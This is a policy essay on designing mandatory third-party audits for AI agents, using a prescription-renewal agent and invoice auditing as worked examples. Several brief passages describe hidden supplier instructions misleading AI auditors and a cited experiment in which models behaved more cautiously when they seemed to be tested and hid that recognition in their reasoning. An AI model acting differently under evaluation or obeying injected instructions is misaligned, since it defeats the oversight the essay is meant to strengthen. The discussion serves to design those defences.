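Their own results count against these thresholds. An audit that just met the high-risk minimum would have a worst case of 45.8%. The internal team with different technology fails that minimum because it gets only a 1 for control, yet its worst case is 51.6%. The worst case for the safety-critical minimum is 50.9%, also slightly below the internal team's. A 2 for control and a 2 for technology don't represent the same amount of protection, so a strong grade on one question can more than make up for a weak grade on another.

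The top evidence grade also makes no difference to any of the four faults. It would matter if the model included a fault in which the provider invents records before logging them. Every audit with an evidence grade of 2 or less would then have a worst case of zero, including one that met the high-risk minimum. Ghanem and Al-Bander call their minimum grades placeholders, to be replaced once experiments have measured how well each kind of audit works.

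The case for publishing all three grades is stronger than for setting a fixed threshold. A hospital that saw "2, 0, 2" on an audit of its prescription agent, rather than just the word "independent", would know to ask why the auditor had used the same model.

### Hit rates and false alarms

An auditing agent can catch every fault by flagging every invoice, so its hit rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Suppose ten of a company's 10,000 monthly invoices are fraudulent, and the agent flags 90% of those and 1% of the legitimate ones. It would flag nine fraudulent invoices and about 100 legitimate ones. Only about one alarm in 12 would be real, and after a few months staff might stop reading the alarms carefully.

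Ghanem and Al-Bander's model includes no false alarms, so more auditing always looks better in the model. They ask auditors to publish both rates together wherever someone has measured them.

Measurements of the accuracy of audit tools are scarce. One comes from Certisyn, which tested its own verification tool in 2,940 evaluations covering 60 cases and four kinds of fault. The tool raised no false alarms on 60 clean records, but by the rule of three, a false-alarm rate of up to 5% is still plausible. At 10,000 honest invoices a month, that could mean 500 false alarms. The study was not independent, and it tested different faults from those in the purchasing example, with no hidden instructions.

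In Kohli's main test, individual models disagreed with the human majority on 28% to 36% of the sentence pairs. People disagreed among themselves on many of those pairs, so an agent matching invoice numbers should do much better. It might do no better at judging whether an explanation for a late delivery is believable.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose an experiment that would produce more relevant figures. Researchers would plant the four faults, plus invented records, in test agents and have auditing agents with each technology grade look for them. Because the researchers would know where every fault was, they could count the faults that both agents missed, which an auditor of a live system can't do.

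### What audit regulators say about AI tools

The FRC published its guidance in March 2026. FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. The guidance covers audits of company accounts, but an auditor of AI agents would face most of the same problems.

The FRC is more relaxed about shared models than Ghanem and Al-Bander are. It says that different models may have different biases, so one can catch what another missed. But it also thinks a model can usefully review its own output if the prompt gives it different priorities. Both views can be right. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a second run may correct an occasional error, such as skipping a line of an invoice. A second run is much less likely to help if the supplier's hidden note misleads the model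 every time.

The FRC also accepts that an imperfect tool can improve an audit. An agent that missed one duplicate invoice in ten would still find far more duplicates than a person who read 1% of the invoices. Firms should decide how much error to tolerate based on how they will use the results.

Firms are advised to test a tool for the particular task before using it, including on unusual cases and known weaknesses, and to consider testing it again when an update materially changes its performance. These tests matter more because firms can rarely inspect a model's training data. However, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander, a 2025 FRC review found that none of the six largest UK audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

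The US is at an earlier stage. PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists planned staff guidance on the use of "super intelligence" by companies and their auditors. The PCAOB also expects to consider a proposal on auditor independence in early 2027. The proposal would be a natural place to address shared models, but the project's description covers only the existing ethics and independence rules and changes in the audit environment.

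The AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2 reports, advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). An auditor could ask at the same time which model the company uses, and choose a different one for the audit.

### A person has to sign

Ghanem and Al-Bander would let auditing agents look for problems and gather evidence, but not issue the opinion. A named person with the authority to refuse would have to sign it. Large audit firms described a similar division of work in PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024). Some said that under their own policies, which are not PCAOB rules, an employee who uses an AI tool is still responsible for the results, and supervisors should review AI-assisted work as carefully as any other.

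A named signatory gives regulators someone to question and, if necessary, discipline. A person also shares no software with the agent under audit, so a prompt that tricks both that agent and an AI auditor won't work on the person in the same way. PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis expects AI to strengthen accounting but says it can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

The objection is that the signatory may rubber-stamp the agent's work, since nobody can personally verify 10,000 invoice checks. The FRC calls this automation bias and wants firms to train staff to resist it. Botic also warned that relying too much on AI could weaken auditors' scepticism.

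Training alone seems unlikely to be enough. The FRC also suggests that reviewers form their own view of some or all of the material and compare it with the tool's output. The signatory's team could do this for a random sample of invoices, much as independent pharmacists could re-check a sample of the prescription agent's renewals. The team would also need to plant some hidden instructions and duplicate invoices, because a random sample might contain neither.

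Regulators would also have to inspect the auditing agents, since one flawed agent could repeat the same mistake at every client of an audit firm. The PCAOB has traditionally drawn conclusions about a whole firm from some of its audits. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis proposed concentrating instead on each firm's system of quality control and using individual audits to check that the system works. For auditing agents, an inspector could start with the firm's records of how it tests and updates the software, then plant a few faults to see whether the agent finds them.

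## What a mandate for critical agents would need

Mandatory audits need people to do them, a standard for those people to use and an official who will act on a bad report. A law can set the date when audits become mandatory, but it can't supply these. Some of them already exist in part for AI agents. Accredited certifiers can check how a company manages its AI, and a few developers have begun to let outsiders study their most capable models. But there are no agreed tests for agents and no body that inspects the auditors' work, and few laws let anyone stop an agent because of an audit.

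### Who could do the audits

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies, employing about 12,500 people, in the country's market for AI assurance, meaning services and tools for checking whether AI is trustworthy. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that only 84 of these companies specialise in AI assurance. It also cites a 2022 survey in which only 37% of self-described practitioners of algorithmic auditing had ever taken part in an audit. That share has probably risen since, but the size of the industry is still a poor guide to the number of auditors.

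Finding auditors with the right mix of skills may be harder than finding enough of them. If 1,000 different agents each needed three auditors for a month every year, the work would occupy about 250 full-time auditors. But in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team has to match the development team role for role. For the prescription agent, that might mean a language-model engineer, a security specialist, a pharmacist and someone who understands pharmacy databases, and few audit firms employ all four.

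Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. They also propose training academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills. This could quickly enlarge the pool of auditors, but a student who hopes to work for an AI developer soon has a reason to audit it leniently.

The same authors estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit of a frontier AI system would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. A $1 million audit would be 0.2% of revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold, but it could ruin a start-up whose agent serves five clinics.

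Large fees from a few clients can also make an auditor dependent on them. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. To stay within a 15% limit, a firm with one $1 million AI audit would need almost $6.7 million in total fees, which a small specialist may not have. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors in ways that avoid this dependence. The law Illinois passed in July 2026 still has the developer choose and pay the auditor.

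### Qualifications and accreditation

The most developed rules for AI auditors concern ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. In July 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it (ISO (2025)). A checklist from India's accreditation board, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), reproduces the main rules:

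- An auditor needs at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year with AI systems, and recent practice in auditing.
- A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, data protection, information security or risk, or do their internal audits.
- It must have insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' revenue.
- Before an audit, it must ask what information the client will withhold. If it can't do the job properly without that information, it must refuse to start.

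The last rule is stronger than anything in the Illinois law, which doesn't specify what an auditor should do if a developer holds something back. The experience rules are weaker than they look, because until the end of 2027 someone can qualify to lead an audit team with experience of three information-security audits instead of three AI audits. This is reasonable, since somebody has to lead the first AI audits, but a client could get a team leader who has never audited an AI management system.

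A bigger limitation is that the certificate covers the company's procedures, not its products. The certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the company to label a product. A supplier could therefore have a valid certificate and an agent that renews the wrong doses.

The supply of accredited certifiers is growing. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, had seven certifiers close to accreditation for this standard in its first group and 12 more in its second. BSI was the first to receive UKAS accreditation for it (UKAS), and by March 2026 the American and Dutch bodies had also accredited BSI (BSI (2026)). In August, the training and certification company PECB became the first organisation UKAS accredited to certify individual auditors of AI management systems (PECB (2026)).

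The UK government nevertheless decided that it was too early to accredit AI assurance firms in general. UKAS can assess certifiers against one management standard, but assurance firms sell many different services, and the government feared that certifying their methods would imply a consensus that doesn't exist. It chose to build a profession first, and a group led by BCS, the British professional body for computing, started work in June 2026 with a one-year term (BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*). The group is meant to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills auditors need, and map the information they need from clients. All three tasks were still unfinished in September, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026).

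A voluntary code would let a careless auditor keep working, so this plan won't be enough for a mandate by itself. It is also unclear how much qualifications can do. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 assurance professionals and other experts, who agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of risk management, but not on how much of each or on who should certify them.

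### An auditor of the auditors

Accreditation checks whether a firm can do good work, but someone also has to check the work itself. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and investors learned how misleading its audited accounts had been. The board writes standards for the auditors of US-listed companies, inspects some of their audits and can punish the firms. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI auditors. It would need government approval for its standards, but it could pay staff more than the government does, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its inspectors might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as engineers repeated pollution readings in Gujarat.

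The evidence that PCAOB inspections improve audits is suggestive at best. Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, and Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, relay a staff report that audit quality kept rising in 2025. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, reports that the six largest firms also did better in their latest inspections. But these are the regulator's own measurements, and inspectors would also find fewer problems if they became more lenient, picked easier audits, or looked for things that firms had learned to get right. Better evidence would come from comparing foreign audit firms in countries that admit PCAOB inspectors with similar firms in countries that have kept them out.

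Later figures may be hard to compare with these, because the PCAOB's chair plans to change inspections (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). A new body for AI could avoid some of this uncertainty if, starting in its first year, it chose at random which audits to repeat. It could then see whether inspected auditors became more accurate than those not yet inspected.

### What an auditor can honestly sign

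Research on AI auditing offers few ready-made criteria. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed work on audits of whole AI systems and found that over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. Most had no external, independent auditor, and over half of the documents did not clearly identify the auditor. It concludes that these audits look more like evaluations.

An auditor can still sign useful statements if they are narrow enough. The table gives four invented examples for the prescription agent.

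| Statement | Could an auditor support it today? |
|---|---|
| A physician read every referred case within a day from January to June | Yes, with reliable records and interviews |
| Version 4.2 handled 2,990 of 3,000 invented patients correctly | Yes, for that version and those patients |
| Fewer than one real renewal in 1,000 contains a serious error | Only with a large random sample and a trustworthy way to judge each case |
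| The agent will never try to get around its limits | No, because there is no accepted test |

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a method for statements like the first. They interview everyone with a role in an AI system, from managers to the people it affects, examine data and test results, and grade each stage of the work against a list of good practices. They tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. This is early evidence, and neither system was an agent that acts on its own. The researchers also don't claim to have shown that a better process causes better results, so an auditor shouldn't present a favourable opinion on a company's process as proof that its agent is safe.

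Test results are also imperfect evidence, because an agent may behave differently in real use. In an experiment Krywko describes, Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models were somewhat more cautious with users who seemed to work at AI companies. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. An audit opinion based on invented patients should therefore say so, and the auditor should compare the results with a sample of real cases.

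### How much the auditor can see

In Brundage and colleagues' scheme for frontier AI developers, the auditor spends more time, sees more information and relies less on the company's claims at each higher level of assurance.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One system in several versions, and a few internal documents | Practices that differ from the documents; undisclosed models |
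| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, decisions, incident records and training data; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | The same, plus hardware checks, tamper-evident records everywhere and short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

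They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The Illinois law falls between the two, because its auditors can demand far more documents than the first level requires but have no express right to the interviews that the second depends on. Chiodo thinks the lack of a right to interviews matters a great deal, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask about them "can't get anything done".

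Testing from outside is weak because the tester may be examining the wrong thing. A company can have a careful public product and a riskier internal one. It can loosen a filter or connect a new tool the day after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out in pieces when it works as an agent. Good security around the public service does not help if a thief can copy the model from a poorly guarded server. Brundage and colleagues call these "abstraction errors", meaning that the tester's finding is correct for one part but misleading about the whole.

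The prescription agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. An outsider with a test account could discover that it gives the wrong dose to an invented patient with kidney disease, but couldn't tell whether real patients get the same version or whether anyone reads the referral queue.

When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. That seems right for a mandate, because otherwise a company could do better by hiding a bad record than by showing it.

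### Legal protection for auditors

If an auditor tests the live prescription service with invented patients, the supplier could close the auditor's account for breaking its terms of service, and the auditor might also be breaking a law against obtaining prescriptions under a false name. A mandate should explicitly permit such tests and require the auditor to cancel any prescription before a pharmacy fills it.

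Researchers who test AI without a contract need protection even more. Speakers at a 2024 workshop that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy helped organise called for "safe harbours" like those in software security, where many companies promise not to punish people who report flaws responsibly. One speaker, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, pointed out that it is often unclear whom to tell about a flaw. A flaw in a language model could affect every company that has built a product on that model. A mandate could settle this for auditors by naming the agent's supplier, the model's developer and the regulator as the parties to notify.

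Brundage and colleagues would give testers a safe harbour from lawsuits and account suspensions if they follow published rules, report what they find responsibly and take no confidential data. A mandate also needs an exception to confidentiality agreements, so that suppliers can't use them to stop auditors from talking to the regulator.

Liability for a wrong opinion is more difficult. An auditor that faces no liability may be careless. But if a firm that earned $400,000 from an audit can face a $50 million claim, sensible firms will avoid the most dangerous agents, which most need an audit. The insurance rule in ISO/IEC 42006 makes this worse for small auditors because the required cover rises with the client's revenue.

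A reasonable compromise would protect auditors who followed the official standards in good faith and hold the rest liable up to an insured amount. Even after an audit, the supplier should remain fully liable to patients and have enough insurance to pay them, because otherwise victims might find, as PIP's did, that the company has no money left. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people", as legal immunity in exchange for a shallow audit would.

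### Who can stop the agent

An audit report does little for patients if it goes only to the company, or to an official who, like Illinois's attorney general, can sue but can't suspend a model. California's SB 53 leaves risk management mostly to developers and gives government bodies a role in checking developers' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, supports this approach but says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

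The most practical supervisor for agents in hospitals, banks and power grids is the regulator that already licenses the organisation. A medical regulator can recognise a dangerous prescription renewal and usually has some power over who may prescribe. It probably knows little about language models, so it would need technical help from a central AI office. That office would also be the natural supervisor for the few companies that develop the models.

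A mandate that lets a regulator stop an agent also needs a plan for the people who rely on that agent. If the regulator shuts down the prescription agent on a Friday afternoon, thousands of patients may run out of pills, and knowing this may make the regulator hesitate to act. The supplier should have to keep enough physicians on call to take over urgent renewals.

### Objections to a mandate

Cost is a serious problem for small firms. The UK government cites a 2021 survey on a certification scheme for cybersecurity products, which found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms stayed out because of the price. If 500 clinics used the same agent, they could share one $400,000 audit for $800 each, but for a start-up with a new agent and five clinics, the same audit would cost $80,000 per clinic. A mandate could pool the fees or let very small trials run under close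 physician review first. It would probably still favour large suppliers somewhat.

Developers also worry about leaks, since each extra person with access to a model's weights could steal them or be hacked. Companies already accept a similar risk from financial auditors, potential buyers and the hackers they hire to test their defences. To reduce the risk, an auditor can work on the company's premises, and different members of the team can see different secrets. More ambitious tools let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but they have so far been tried only on small systems. For now, some of the deepest access will depend on trust and legal penalties.

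The objection about false comfort is harder to answer. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit rules out fraud and auditors promise much less. People will probably misunderstand AI audits too. A regulator can reduce the damage by banning advertisements that claim more than the auditor's opinion does and by publishing what the auditor didn't examine. But if audits can be no more thorough than a quick look at a few documents, a legislature would do better to wait, or to require evaluations and call them evaluations rather than audits.

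Critics also point out that an agent may change several times before its audit is finished. Brundage and colleagues propose checking different things at different intervals. An auditor might review management once a year, examine each new model when it arrives and monitor the agent's behaviour continuously with software. The audit opinion would lapse automatically after an important change. But nobody has agreed on which changes count as important, and under a strict rule, auditors could end up re-examining harmless updates every week.

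Finally, the government could do the testing itself, with inspectors who have no client to please and may be able to act on what they find. Brundage and colleagues object that governments struggle to hire experts and keep up with the technology, and that no single institution should have all the power over AI oversight. These are good reasons not to rely only on government, but they don't show that private auditors should do most of the work everywhere. Resident inspectors could cover the few frontier developers, while private auditors under government supervision seem more realistic for thousands of hospitals and banks.

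### A draft mandate for the prescription agent

The draft below applies these points to the agent that renews prescriptions. All its figures are illustrative, as are the prices and volumes in the discussion after it.

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any agent that prepares or sends renewals for patients in the state needs an audit within a year of its first renewal, or sooner if it is to work without a physician's prior approval, and every year after that |
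| Appointment | The medical regulator draws the auditor by lot from an accredited list, for three years |
| Payment | The supplier pays the state $1 per renewal, and the state pays the auditor a fixed fee |
| Records | The supplier keeps a tamper-evident log for three years and sends the regulator a fingerprint of it every day |
| Sample size | 3,000 real renewals, chosen at random, and 3,000 invented patients with dangerous conditions or drug combinations |
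| Re-audit | Required after a new model, a longer drug list, a power to change doses, a longer supply, a lost data source or less physician review |
| Publication | The regulator publishes the opinion, the error counts and any refusal of access within 30 days |
| Suspension | The auditor reports urgent dangers within 24 hours, and the regulator can stop the agent for one drug, at one clinic or everywhere |

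A physician's approval could delay the first audit by up to a year but not remove the need for it, so a clinic couldn't avoid the audit by having a physician click "approve" without reading. The supplier would undergo the main audit. Clinics would get a much smaller check, with unannounced visits to a few each year to see whether anyone handles the referred cases.

The auditor would have to disclose which AI model its software uses, and the regulator would reject any auditor whose software uses the same model as the agent. The supplier would also file the latest audit report on the developer of the agent's model, once such reports are available under Illinois's law.

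A levy of $1 per renewal would raise $600,000 a year from an agent that handles 600,000 renewals. If its audit cost $450,000, including a second team to repeat part of the work, the state would have $150,000 left for auditing smaller suppliers' agents. A supplier with 20,000 renewals would pay $20,000, so a $150,000 audit of its agent would use $130,000 of that surplus. A state with many tiny suppliers would need a higher levy or some public money.

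The log would have to record the agent's version, the patient's answers, the pharmacy network's actual reply, the guideline applied and the name of any physician who approved the renewal. The auditor would compare the log with the pharmacies' files to find prescriptions missing from the log.

By the rule of three, 3,000 renewals without a serious error would make a serious error rate above one in 1,000 implausible. For the first audit, the renewals would come from a period in which a physician approved each one, so that period would have to cover many more patients than Doctronic's 250. Independent pharmacists with access to the patients' health records would decide each case without seeing the agent's decision. At ten minutes a case and $100 an hour, this would take 500 hours and cost $50,000, a fairly small part of the audit's cost.

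A single error shouldn't lead to automatic failure. Even a very good agent, with one serious error in 10,000 renewals, would have a 26% chance of making at least one in a sample of 3,000. The auditor could respond to one error by checking another 1,750 renewals and pass the agent if those contained none. The good agent's chance of failing would then fall to about 7%. An agent with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would pass about 8% of the time instead of 5%, which seems acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms.

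The regulator would measure changes from the last audited version, so successive small changes would be counted together. Some re-audits could reuse earlier work. After a change of model, the auditor could rerun the tests on the 3,000 invented patients within days, while physicians went back to approving every real renewal until the auditor had finished. Adding one low-risk drug to the list might need only tests and a short period of review for that drug.

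The auditor would send the report to the supplier and the regulator on the same day. The supplier would have ten working days to point out factual mistakes, and the regulator would publish the supplier's reply alongside the opinion. The regulator could redact patients' details and the test cases, which developers might otherwise train the agent to pass, but not the number of errors.

Suppose the pharmacists find four serious errors, all in renewals of a blood thinner where the pharmacy network had returned an old dose. The regulator could stop the agent from renewing blood thinners that afternoon and let it keep renewing vitamin D. If the auditor then found that the agent used the same outdated records for other drugs, the regulator could extend the order to all of them. The supplier could appeal, but the order would stay in force during the appeal, and the agent could resume those renewals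 only after a second auditor had tested the fix.
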